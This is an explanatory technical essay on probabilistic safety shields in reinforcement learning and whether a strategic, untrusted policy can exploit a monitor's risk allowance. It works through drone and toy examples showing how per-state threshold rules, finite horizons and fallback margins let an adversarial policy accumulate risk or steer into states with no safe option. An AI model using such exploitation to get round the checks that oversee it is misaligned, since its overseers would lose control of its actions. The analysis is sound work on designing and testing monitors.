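# Can an untrusted policy exploit a probabilistic safety monitor's risk allowance?

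## The policy, the monitor and the allowance

A probabilistic safety monitor checks each action an automated agent proposes before the agent takes it. The monitor either lets the action through or replaces it with a safer one, and it allows a small probability that the run as a whole ends in disaster. Most researchers call such a monitor a shield. Shields have been developed mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward and no one can predict what it will try.

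Probabilistic safety monitors tolerate some risk because forbidding all risk often means forbidding all action. But a monitor that has to let some dangerous actions through might let through too many if the agent seeks out the occasions when it allows them. Whether that can happen depends on how the monitor accounts for risk, which varies a good deal between monitors.

### A drone with two parcels

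*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains its subject with the example of a drone that must deliver a package through wind and among other aircraft. A smaller version of the example, with invented numbers, is enough to define the terms.

Say the drone has two parcels to deliver in a day. Before the first take-off it may choose to stay in the depot, where it cannot collide with anything. Once it leaves, it flies both deliveries unless a collision ends the day. On each flight the air is calm with probability 0.8 and gusty with probability 0.2, and the drone then takes one of two routes: a short one through a corridor that other aircraft use, or a long one around it. In calm air the short route ends in a collision with probability 0.01 and the long route with probability 0.001. In gusty air the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.02.

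This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, and a known probability for each next state given the current state and action. The collision is the unsafe state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may use chance, and it may use the history, meaning the states visited and the choices made so far in the run. A monitor takes the history and the policy's proposed choice and returns the choice that the drone will actually execute. (Some monitors instead hand the policy a list of permitted actions beforehand. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to turn either kind into the other, so the difference matters little for what follows.)

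The risk allowance, written ν, is the largest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that the monitor is meant to allow. For the drone, let ν be 0.1 for the day. The allowance applies to the whole run, counted from the start. Most of the difficulty arises because it does not directly set how much risk a single action may carry.

Two numbers describe how dangerous a state is. The lowest achievable risk, V_min, is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if every later action is the safest one. The highest possible risk, V_max, is the same probability if every later action is the most dangerous one. Both equal 1 in an unsafe state. Everywhere else they satisfy

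$$V_{\min}(s)=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

$$V_{\max}(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\max}(s')$$

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In words: average the risk over the possible next states, once for each action, then keep the smallest or the largest average.

For the drone, we solve these backwards from the end of the day. On the second flight, before the weather is known, V_min is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048 and V_max is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068. Over two such flights, the lowest risk is about 0.0096 and the highest about 0.131. At the depot, V_min drops to 0 because the drone can stay there, while V_max remains 0.131. An allowance of 0.1 falls between these two values, which is the only case where a monitor is useful. If V_max at the start were below the allowance, no monitor would be needed, and if V_min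 were above it, no monitor could keep the risk within the allowance.

When a run can loop, the equations can have more than one solution. If the drone can hover in place, for example, the equation for hovering reduces to V = V, which every number solves. The right solution is the smallest one, and setting every safe state to 0 and then applying the equations repeatedly gives it. Stopping after h rounds gives the risk within the next h steps, which is the version Könighofer and colleagues use. In their grid, one cell lies next to a building, and the wind pushes the drone diagonally with probability 1 − p. Flying east from that cell always causes a crash, and flying north causes one with probability 1 − p, so the lowest risk in the cell with one step to go is 1 − p. The time to compute all these values grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

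Könighofer and colleagues also have a substantive reason for counting steps, which is that an event with a small fixed probability at every step will almost surely happen eventually. A failure rate of one in a thousand per minute gives about a 63% chance of failure over a thousand minutes, and a probability of 1 over unlimited time. An allowance for the probability of ever failing therefore excludes nearly as much as an absolute ban, so they often limit the allowance to a mission time or a battery life.

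### The monitor with no allowance

Setting ν to zero gives the oldest and best understood monitor in this line of work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds it by discarding the probabilities and treating anything the environment might do, however improbable, as a move an opponent could make. The agent and this opponent play a safety game, which the agent wins if the play never visits an unsafe state.

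An algorithm solves the game by first marking the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some reply that leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid the unsafe states forever, no matter how the environment behaves. The monitor allows an action if every possible outcome stays inside the winning region, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition.

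The rule checks only one step ahead, but the winning region already accounts for later steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, the outflow can be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The monitor blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank has not overflowed, but opening the valve could add six litres before it can be closed.

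A good monitor is sound and fully permissive. A monitor is sound if no policy, however strategic, exceeds the allowance under it, and fully permissive if it never interferes with a policy that is already within the allowance. The zero-allowance monitor has both properties.

Soundness follows by induction. The run starts in the winning region, every executed action keeps it there, and every state in the region offers at least one such action, so the monitor always has a safe action to substitute. This holds whatever the agent's goals are. Alshiekh and colleagues prove correctness for every sequence of events that the environment, monitor and learner can produce together, including those in which the learner tries to cause a violation. They also do not assume that the learner becomes safe. In one of their training schemes, the learner receives the normal reward even when the monitor has replaced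 its action, so it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and the monitor has to stay in place after training.

To show permissiveness, suppose the monitor blocks an action. Some possible outcome of that action lies outside the winning region, where no later behaviour can bring the risk down to zero. Any policy that would have taken the action at that point, in a run that can actually occur, therefore has a positive overall risk and already exceeded the allowance. The claim is a little weaker when the monitor has only a rough abstraction of the environment, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction. In that case, the monitor blocks an action only if it would be unsafe in some environment that fits the abstraction. Soundness also depends on the abstraction, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something the abstraction rules out.

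This simple rule works because the allowance is zero. A policy's total risk is a weighted sum of its risks across the different ways a run can unfold, and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. The monitor can therefore judge the current run without knowing what the policy would have done in other circumstances, such as different weather. With a positive allowance, a policy may take a lot of risk in one situation because it takes little in another, and Heck and colleagues prove that the two guarantees are then not always compatible.

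The zero-allowance monitor grounds the drone every day, even in calm air, because every flight carries some chance of a collision and only staying in the depot keeps the risk at zero. Careful flying would hold that risk under one per cent. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but can fail at any moment. A model in which an opponent decides when they fail is too pessimistic to be of much use. If even the depot carried some risk, there would be no winning region to compute, and the designer would have to relax the requirement.

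Heck and colleagues measured how many of an agent's choices a zero-allowance monitor let through on four small benchmarks, all of which have at least one policy with zero risk. In a five-by-three grid with slippery cells and a pit, the monitor let through 2% of the choices of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Without the monitor, that agent fell into the pit with probability 0.125. For the same kind of agent, the monitor let through about 21% of choices in the smaller of two drone-delivery grids and 77% in a power-management problem. A zero-allowance monitor therefore blocks nearly everything only in some environments. How much it blocks depends on how much of the useful behaviour carries at least a trace of risk, which is likely to be a lot outside toy problems.

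### What the worst policy can extract

To ask what an ill-intentioned policy could do with a positive allowance, it helps to treat policy and monitor as opponents. A stochastic game is an MDP in which two or more players with different aims influence what happens next. The model goes back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*; Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version two players stand in one of finitely many positions. Each picks an option without seeing the other's pick, one pays the other an amount that depends on both picks, and then the game either stops or moves to another position, with probabilities that again depend on both picks. Every position k has a value Φ, the amount the first player can secure on average, and the values solve

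$$\Phi^k=\mathrm{val}\Big(a^k_{ij}+\sum_l p^{kl}_{ij}\,\Phi^l\Big)$$

Here a is the payment, p is the probability of moving from position k to position l, i and j are the two players' picks, and "val" is the value of the one-shot game played with those totals. According to a review of *Stochastic Games* in a mathematical database, both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

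The equation has the same form as the one for V_max, with "val" in place of the maximum, because an MDP is a stochastic game with a single player, as Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. When all players but one commit to fixed strategies that depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP.

A monitor is a player that has committed. The policy proposes, the monitor answers by a rule fixed in advance, and chance picks the next state. (If lowering the risk were the monitor's only aim the game would be dull, since it could substitute the safest action every time and hold the risk at V_min. It is the wish to interfere little that gives the policy room.) Once the rule is on the table, the worst policy is the solution of a maximisation. Write m for whatever the monitor remembers about the run so far, and A(s, m) for the actions that the policy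 can get executed in state s, whether as proposals that the monitor allows or as the monitor's own substitutes. The highest risk that the monitor permits is then

$$W(s,m)=\max_{a\in A(s,m)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s',m')$$

with W equal to 1 in unsafe states and m′ the monitor's updated memory. The monitor is sound exactly when W at the start is no more than ν. This is the V_max equation again, on a smaller set of actions and with the monitor's memory added to the state.

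Suppose the drone's operator installs a monitor that permits the short route once a day and replaces any second attempt with the long route. The memory m is a single bit that records whether the permission has been used. On the second flight, the highest risk a policy can cause is 0.068 if the permission is still available and 0.0048 if it has been used. If the first flight is in calm air, the highest total risk for the day is about 0.015 if the policy uses the permission on that flight and 0.069 if it saves it. In gusts, the corresponding totals are 0.303 and 0.087. The worst policy therefore uses the permission on the first flight if there are gusts, and otherwise takes the long route and saves the permission in case there are gusts later. Its risk over the day is 0.116, which exceeds the allowance of 0.1.

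Two other policies that also leave the depot every day provide a comparison. A reward-seeking policy, rewarded for speed and battery life, might take the short route in calm air and the long one in gusts, when a headwind in the corridor drains the battery. A random policy chooses either route with equal probability. The table gives each policy's probability of a collision during the day.

| Policy | No monitor | Short route once a day |
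|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Random | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| Strategic | 0.131 | 0.116 |

This monitor is not sound, but an engineer who tested it with only the first two policies would find it comfortably within the allowance. The strategic policy is chosen with full knowledge of the monitor's rule to make disaster as likely as the rule permits. The restriction makes disaster only slightly less likely under this policy, because it counts short routes regardless of when the drone takes them.

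The worst strategic policy against a monitor with finite memory can be a lookup table from states (including the monitor's memory) to actions. Neyman proves that in a finite MDP some policy without memory or randomness achieves the best long-run average reward. If the reward is 1 for each step in the unsafe state, which the run can never leave, and 0 elsewhere, the long-run average is the probability of ending there, so such a table maximizes that probability. A learning algorithm can find the table. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the environment and monitor together form a standard MDP, provided the monitor's way of choosing substitutes does not change over time, and conclude that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge behind a monitor. They wanted a monitored agent to still be able to learn its task, but the same argument implies that an agent rewarded for collisions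 would learn the worst policy the monitor permits.

Some monitors keep track of the entire history, so the set of possible memories is no longer finite, but the calculation can still work. Heck and colleagues consider monitors that hold a finite list of histories, each with a choice that the monitor allows there. They run the recursion over histories instead of states, take the largest risk among the listed choices, and use V_min where the list ends. The monitor is sound if and only if the resulting risk at the start is at most ν. So in a known, finite model, it is often practical to compute exactly the worst risk a monitor permits. Computing V_min, which takes the same sort of work as computing a worst case over states, took under a second on each of their benchmarks, the largest of which has about 87,000 states.

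Experiments usually report how often particular agents reach an unsafe state under the monitor. Heck and colleagues used three agents: a greedy one that maximises reward and ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that picks uniformly at random. In the power-management problem, they tested a monitor that applies a threshold at each state, with an allowance of 0.2. The monitor blocked none of their choices. The timid agent reached an unsafe state with probability 0.063 and the random agent with probability 0.131, both within the allowance, but the greedy agent exceeded it, with probability 0.479.

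Which agent is riskiest depends on the environment and the monitor, so a greedy agent is not always a good stand-in for the worst case. In the smaller drone benchmark without a monitor, the random agent crashed with probability 0.962 and the greedy agent with probability 0.240. With the threshold monitor, the random agent's risk fell to 0.052, while the greedy agent's did not change. None of the three agents was built to exploit the monitor, so even 0.479 is only a lower bound on the risk that monitor permits. The choice of test agent hardly matters for the monitors that Heck and colleagues prove sound, because the proofs cover every policy.

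It is worth computing the risk from a policy that seeks disaster, even though most agents seek something else and cause accidents only along the way. This worst case bounds the risk from every policy, including incompetent ones and those whose reward lies on the far side of a dangerous corridor, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which kind of policy the monitor is overseeing. The bound is only as accurate as the monitor's model of the world, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that a monitor cannot prevent harm that its model leaves out.

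## A two-branch game that no monitor can win outright

If the risk allowance is positive, no monitor can be both sound and fully permissive in every environment. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state game small enough to check by hand.

The game starts with a coin toss that the agent cannot influence, which sends the run left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side, the agent then chooses once between a safe action, which ends the run harmlessly, and a risky action, which always causes disaster. The allowance ν is 0.5. A deterministic policy picks one action for each side, so there are four such policies.

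| On the left | On the right | Probability of disaster | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

### The two guarantees and the proof

Write risk(π) for the probability that policy π ever reaches an unsafe state, and π^M for the policy that results when monitor M oversees π. Heck and colleagues call soundness strong safety, and full permissiveness strong permissiveness:

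$$\text{Strong safety:}\quad \mathrm{risk}(\pi^{M})\le\nu\ \text{ for every policy } \pi$$

$$\text{Strong permissiveness:}\quad \pi^{M}=\pi\ \text{ for every policy } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{risk}(\pi)\le\nu$$

Now suppose that M is strongly permissive.

1. The policy that is risky only on the left has a risk of 0.5, so M must leave it alone. When the coin sends the run left and the policy proposes the risky action, M lets the action through.
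2. The policy that is risky only on the right also has a risk of 0.5. By the same reasoning, M lets the risky action through on the right.
3. Put M in charge of the policy that is risky on both sides. If the run goes left, M receives the history "start, left" and the proposal "risky". It received exactly the same input in step 1, and a monitor is a fixed rule, so it gives the same answer. If the run goes right, the same holds with step 2.

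The monitor allows both risky proposals, and disaster is certain. So a strongly permissive monitor cannot be strongly safe in this game. A strongly safe monitor has to refuse the risky action in at least one branch, and so interferes with a policy that was within the allowance.

Letting the monitor randomize doesn't help. Suppose it executes a risky proposal with probability u on the left and v on the right, and otherwise substitutes the safe action. The policy that is risky on both sides then has a risk of (u + v)/2, so strong safety requires u + v to be at most 1. At least one of u and v is therefore at most a half, so some acceptable policy has its risky action overridden at least half the time. Thus, even a randomized monitor can't be both strongly safe and *almost* strongly permissive here.

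We can gauge how much a sound monitor has to interfere with acceptable policies by looking at policies that randomise. Let x be the probability that the policy chooses the risky action on the left, and y the same on the right. The policy is acceptable if x + y is at most 1, so the acceptable policies fill a triangle, half of the unit square. But the monitor has to assess each probability without access to the other, so it accepts every combination of the x values and y values it allows. The policies it accepts therefore have to fit in a rectangle inside the triangle. The largest such rectangle covers half the triangle, so by this measure a sound monitor interferes with at least half of the acceptable policies. The measure counts every mixture as equally important, though an engineer would usually care about only a few of them.

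### Smaller allowances, and the drone again

The allowance is 0.5 only to keep the arithmetic simple. For any other ν strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues reduce the problem to the same game by adding outcomes that the agent cannot affect. For example, let q be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The run goes at random to the left branch with probability q, to the right branch with probability q, directly to disaster with probability ν − q, and directly to a harmless end otherwise. A policy that is never risky then has a risk of ν − q, one that is risky on a single side has a risk of exactly ν, and one that is risky on both sides has a risk of ν + q, so the same proof applies. With ν = 0.1, the four policies have risks of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.15.

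Other games produce an excess much larger than 0.05. Suppose that ν is 0.1 and chance picks one of ten equally likely corridors, each with a safe action and a risky one. A policy that takes the risky action in one corridor and the safe action in the other nine is within the allowance, whichever corridor that is. A fully permissive monitor must therefore allow the risky action in all ten, so a strategic policy can make disaster certain. Lowering the allowance to 0.01 doesn't prevent this, because a game with a hundred corridors has the same problem.

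The conflict also occurs in less contrived settings. In the drone example, the weather on the first flight can serve as the coin. A policy that takes the short route on both flights if the day starts calm, and the long route on both if it starts gusty, has a risk of about 0.067 over the day. The reverse policy, which takes the short routes only on days that start gusty, has a risk of about 0.074. Both are within the drone's allowance of 0.1, so a fully permissive monitor must leave both alone. But then it must also leave alone the policy that always takes the short route, which has the highest possible risk, 0.131.

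### Why the history does not settle it

The allowance applies to all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities, but the monitor observes only one run. In the two-branch game, every run of the unacceptable policy looks just like a run of some acceptable policy. The two policies differ only in what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way, which the history does not record.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish properties of a single run from properties of a system's whole set of runs, which they call hyperproperties. In one of their examples, a rule that the mean response time *in each run* must stay under a second can be checked one run at a time, but a rule that the mean *over all runs* must stay under a second can't, because how slow one run may be depends on how fast the others are. A positive risk allowance is also a rule about the whole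 set of runs. "Never reach an unsafe state" is a rule about single runs, which is why the monitor with no allowance avoids the problem.

As in the two-branch game, permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together in games without chance. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, ask when a player has a most permissive winning strategy, meaning one that allows every behaviour that any winning strategy allows. They show that such a strategy exists only if the game is essentially about staying out of bad positions. In their counterexample, the player may pass through a certain position any finite number of times but loses by passing through it forever. A strategy that limits the passes to five, six or any other number wins. A strategy that allowed everything these strategies allow would put no limit on the passes, so it could lose.

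The dependence on runs that did not happen is an old puzzle in constrained optimisation. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a limit on averages can make the best policy look wrong when judged partway through a run. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example. With probability 0.5, the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state, y, where the agent chooses between two options. The option with the higher reward leads to bad states 10% of the time. Taking it would bring the overall average to 15%, above the limit of 12.5%, so the agent has to decline it. An agent that had started at y could have taken it. The other region therefore still restricts the agent's choice at y, even though the process can no longer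 enter that region.

Chong and colleagues also describe a case where the same effect loosens the limit. A person who might win a lottery wants to keep the overall chance of going broke below some level. Winning is so unlikely that what the person does afterward barely affects that chance, so the limit allows a winner to squander everything. Any allowance for the whole run likewise permits almost anything in situations that rarely arise, which is worrying when the policy is strategic.

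One way to avoid such results is to require the limit to hold in every run, not just on average. Haviv favoured this, but Chong and colleagues point out that no policy would then be acceptable in Haviv's own example, since half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states. They suggest applying the limit only to what the agent's decisions can still affect. In the two-branch game, a separate limit of 0.5 on each side would forbid taking the risky action with probability 1 on either side. A monitor could enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule would be stricter than the original.

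Haviv's example still differs from the two-branch game because the agent has no decisions to make in the other region. Anyone who knows the model can therefore work out how much of the limit remains at y (5% of the time in bad states). In the two-branch game, how much remains on the left depends on what the policy would do on the right, and someone who knows only the environment can't work that out.

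A better memory does not help the monitor either, because no run visits both sides of the game, so the monitor has no earlier conflicting decision to remember. Memory helps when the conflicting decisions fall within the same run, as in an example from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015). In that example, the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is 0.3, and the agent has two options at each of two states. Three of the four combinations are safe, and the fourth reaches a bad state with probability 0.36. A rule that allows, at each state, whatever some safe policy would do there also allows the fourth combination. Junges and colleagues note that adding memory would in principle solve this, since a monitor that remembers the first decision can restrict the second. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which any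 policy that takes a certain risky action at most once meets the requirement. A monitor with memory could permit that action at the second state only if the agent did not take it at the first.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a monitor with an exact model of the MDP, a full record of the current run, the probabilities with which the policy is about to choose, and unlimited computing time. The monitor lacks only records of earlier runs and information about what the policy would do after histories that have not occurred. Records of earlier runs could help if the policy never changed, but a strategic policy might change. In the two-branch game, the monitor could detect that the policy is risky on a branch only when the policy proposes the risky action there.

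A monitor with both guarantees must therefore fall outside the theorem's assumptions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that appears to have both. The paper covers MDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets, and it proves that every policy the shield admits is safe and that every safe policy is admissible. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which each set has one member, so the two-branch game should be covered. Both results can be right only if the shield uses more information than the history and the current choice, or if admitting a policy means something weaker than never changing its choices. Designers can give a monitor more information by requiring the policy to supply it, and *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for this by adding to the MDP's state before restricting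 the agent's actions.

The theorem shows that for each allowance strictly between 0 and 1, at least one MDP has this conflict, not that every MDP does. If V_max at the start is within the allowance, a monitor that never intervenes has both guarantees. If the agent makes only one decision, at the start, the monitor sees the entire policy and can compute its risk. The monitor can also add up the risk exactly over a longer run if the policy does not randomise and every action leads either to disaster or to one particular next state, because only one history then avoids disaster.

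That last condition matters because the conflict can arise even in a predictable environment if the policy supplies the coin flip itself. Suppose nothing in the environment is left to chance, and the agent first picks one of two harmless actions, then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. A policy that makes the first pick at random recreates the two-branch game, because its later choice can depend on the first pick and the monitor again sees only one of the two branches.

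Sound monitors can still be useful. In the two-branch game, a monitor that permits the risky action on the left and never on the right is sound, and it does not interfere with two of the three acceptable deterministic policies. Losing the third matters only if someone wanted it. A fully permissive monitor must allow every policy within the allowance, including the drone policy that takes the short route only on days that start gusty, and it is hard to see why an operator would want that one. A designer who knows which behaviour is worth permitting may therefore lose little by giving up some permissiveness.

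## Thresholds applied one state at a time

Many probabilistic monitors give up soundness instead. In return, they need no memory of the run. For each proposed action, the monitor looks up one number and compares it with a threshold. The number is the action's best-case risk, meaning the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes this action now and the safest action at every later step:

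$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

Two common rules apply a threshold one state at a time. One compares an action's best-case risk with a fixed number, and the other compares it with V_min, the smallest best-case risk among the state's actions.

### A limit relative to the safest action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the relative rule, which they call a δ-shield. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the monitor allows action a in state s if

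$$\delta\cdot Q_{\min}(s,a)\le V_{\min}(s)$$

An allowed action can therefore be up to 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, or up to twice as risky when δ = 0.5. When δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and when δ = 0, every action passes.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. The δ-shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available. The shield also leaves V_min unchanged in every state, because it never removes the actions that achieve it. The designer can therefore work out the rule for each state separately.

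Papers differ on what a high threshold means. The introduction by Jansen and colleagues describes a monitor that blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than δ relative to the optimum, which sounds as if a larger δ were more lenient. Their formula works the other way, as they also point out, and Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, keep both statements. A thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), restates the rule with a factor λ that multiplies the best achievable chance of staying *safe*. A larger λ is again stricter, but the numbers come out very differently. If the safest action fails 10% of the time, δ = 0.5 allows actions that fail up to 20% of the time, while λ = 0.5 allows anything that fails up to 55% of the time. (The thesis's own worked example uses 20%, which seems to belong to the original rule.)

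The δ-shield is useless for the drone. V_min is 0 at the depot because the drone can stay there, so taking off fails the test for every δ above 0. More generally, a run that starts in a state where V_min is 0 only ever reaches other such states, so the δ-shield does exactly what the zero-allowance monitor does. Heck and colleagues saw this on all their benchmarks.

Suppose instead that the drone has to fly. On the second flight, in calm air, the short route has a risk of 0.01 and the long route 0.001, a ratio of 10. On the first flight, the risk of the second flight is added to both routes, so their risks are 0.0148 and 0.0058, a ratio of about 2.5. With δ = 0.3, the monitor allows the short route on the first flight but blocks it on the second in the same weather. A δ-shield therefore permits more additional risk now when more unavoidable risk lies ahead.

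### A fixed limit over the next few steps

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the absolute rule for a monitor that estimates the transition probabilities as it goes. It has a horizon of h steps and two thresholds, θ and κ. The monitor allows an action if some way of continuing keeps the run safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the best available. Write Q and V with a superscript h for risks within h steps. The set of allowed actions is then

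$$\{a: Q^{h}_{\min}(s,a)\le\theta\}\quad\text{or, if that set is empty,}\quad\{a: Q^{h}_{\min}(s,a)\le V^{h}_{\min}(s)+\kappa\}$$

Brorholt and colleagues base the rule on *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Könighofer and colleagues use the same main condition, with ε in place of θ.

This rule works well for the drone. Suppose θ is 0.1, equal to the allowance, and the horizon covers the whole day. The monitor allows the drone to leave the depot, since careful flying carries a risk of only 0.0096. It allows the short route in calm air, where the best-case risk is at most 0.015, and blocks it in gusts, where the best-case risk is at least 0.30. The reward-seeking policy already flies this way, so the monitor never interferes with it. The highest risk the strategic policy can reach is 0.024 over the day, by copying the reward-seeking policy.

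But this result depends on the day being short. With ten parcels instead of two, the same policy has a risk of 0.114, which exceeds the allowance, although careful flying would keep the risk at 0.047. Even a monitor that looks ahead to the end of the day still allows every choice the policy makes.

### Small risks, taken over and over

A simpler example than the drone makes the arithmetic easier. In some state the agent can either stop, which is perfectly safe, or work, which causes disaster with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns it to the same state. With θ = 0.01, the monitor allows the agent to work because it could stop immediately afterwards. If no disaster occurs, the monitor allows it to work again for the same reason. A policy that always works has a 63% chance of disaster after 100 steps and a 99% chance after 500.

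The calculation relies on the monitor being able to stop the agent. But the monitor never does, because at each check, stopping one step later would still be safe enough.

Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor is memoryless "for tractability" and so ignores the risk accumulated before the current state. Könighofer and colleagues give an example of a risky action that a policy can take once and still meet the safety requirement. They choose a monitor that ignores whether the agent has already taken the action, and they acknowledge that a policy may then take it at every step and violate the requirement. Forbidding the action works in this example, but in general such a rule can leave the agent with no permitted action even when safe policies exist. Rules that depend on earlier choices tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Könighofer and colleagues also object that these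 rules restrict the agent because of past risks even when those risks caused no harm.

That last objection is partly right about a single run. A drone that has come through the corridor unharmed is in no more danger than one that flew around it. But the risk allowance covers all the runs that could have happened, including those that ended in the corridor. If the monitor gives each surviving run the full allowance again, a strategic policy can keep taking new risks.

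An operator who knows the number of decisions in advance can still get a guarantee from the absolute rule by dividing up the allowance. Suppose the monitor computes risks to the end of the mission. An action allowed under θ then raises the lowest achievable risk by at most θ, averaged over its outcomes, and an action allowed under the fallback raises it by at most κ. Over n decisions, no policy can therefore exceed

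$$V_{\min}(s_0)+n\cdot\max(\theta,\kappa)$$

where s₀ is the starting state. For 100 decisions and an allowance of 0.1, θ and κ would have to be 0.001 in the example of the agent that can stop or work. The agent could then never work at all, although working ten times and stopping would carry a risk of only 0.096. The guarantee is real, but it comes from assuming that the policy will take as much risk as it can at every step, and most policies don't.

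### Steering into states with no good option

The δ-shield blocks the agent from working in that example because V_min is 0. Its weakness is that it compares each action with the safest one available in the current state. If the policy can get into a worse state, the safest action there is riskier, so the shield allows more risk.

Suppose an agent moves along a row of states and can either stop or continue to the next state. Continuing is harmless in itself. Stopping in the first state leads to disaster with probability 0.01, and this probability doubles with each state along the row. With δ = 0.5, the monitor always allows the agent to continue, because the next state is exactly twice as risky as the current one. After six steps, V_min has risen from 0.01 to 0.64, so even the safest action leads to disaster 64% of the time. If the allowance is 0.1, the run exceeds it at the fourth step,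 when V_min reaches 0.16, and no later action can bring the risk back within the allowance. Someone reading the log at that point would find only four uneventful moves.

A stricter δ slows this down. Each allowed action can multiply the lowest achievable risk by at most 1/δ on average, so after n steps

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\min}(s_n)\big]\le\delta^{-n}\,V_{\min}(s_0)$$

With δ = 0.9, the risk takes about 40 steps to rise from 0.01 to 0.64, instead of six. To keep the risk from rising above 0.1 over 100 steps, starting from 0.01, δ would have to be about 0.98. The monitor would then block any action more than about 2% riskier than the safest one.

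The absolute rule handles this row of states better. With θ = 0.1, it allows three steps and blocks the fourth. A designer might therefore consider combining the rules by allowing only actions that pass both.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows why that fails. A run passes through three states. In the last, the run fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. In each of the first two, the agent can either move on safely or take a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on. With an allowance of 0.2, one risky action is acceptable (a total risk of 0.19) but two are not (0.271). In both of these states, V_min is 0.1 and the risky action's best-case risk is 0.19. The action therefore passes both the δ-shield with δ = 0.5 and the absolute rule with θ = 0.2, so a monitor that applies both tests permits it both times. With ten such states before the last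 one, the monitor would permit all ten risky actions, for a total risk of 0.69.

A strategic policy can also exploit a finite horizon. Suppose the monitor checks for risk over the next ten steps, and the agent can enter a one-way corridor with a certain crash eleven steps away. Entering carries no risk within ten steps, so either rule allows it for any δ and any θ. At the next check, the crash is ten steps away and no action can prevent it.

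Designers still have good reasons to use a finite horizon. Failure is nearly certain over unlimited time, and Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model build up as the horizon grows. They used ten steps for Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. With three or four ghosts, a monitor looking ten steps ahead could not keep the player from being surrounded before finishing, even though no one was trying to lead the player into a trap. The share of games won during training rose only from 1% to 7% with three ghosts and stayed at zero with four.

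### When every action is too risky

A monitor must allow some action even when every available action exceeds the threshold, because a drone in the air, for example, will do something even if the monitor refuses every option. This problem never arises with a zero allowance, because the monitor keeps the run inside the winning region. With a positive threshold, the monitor evaluates an action by its average risk across outcomes. It can therefore allow an action that might lead to a state where every action exceeds the threshold, and sooner or later some run will reach such a state.

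The designer therefore has to specify a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action. Jansen and colleagues also allow only the safest action, while Brorholt and colleagues use the more generous margin κ. This margin leaves the agent some choice, but it also means that a strategic policy can benefit from reaching situations in which every action is too risky.

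Suppose the drone's operator lowers θ from 0.1 to 0.01. Taking off is still allowed because its best-case risk is 0.0096. But if gusts come up, every route has a best-case risk of at least 0.02, so none qualifies and the fallback applies. With κ = 0.3, the monitor then allows both the long route and the short one, which it had blocked when θ was 0.1.

| Monitor | Highest risk over the day |
|---|---|
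| None | 0.131 |
| θ = 0.1, any κ | 0.024 |
| θ = 0.01, κ = 0 | 0.017 |
| θ = 0.01, κ = 0.3 | 0.125 |

So tightening the main threshold makes the worst case about five times worse if κ is large. The margin of 0.3 is deliberately too large, and an operator would probably choose a smaller one. But even κ = 0 only prevents the policy from making a bad situation worse, and doesn't prevent it from getting into that situation.

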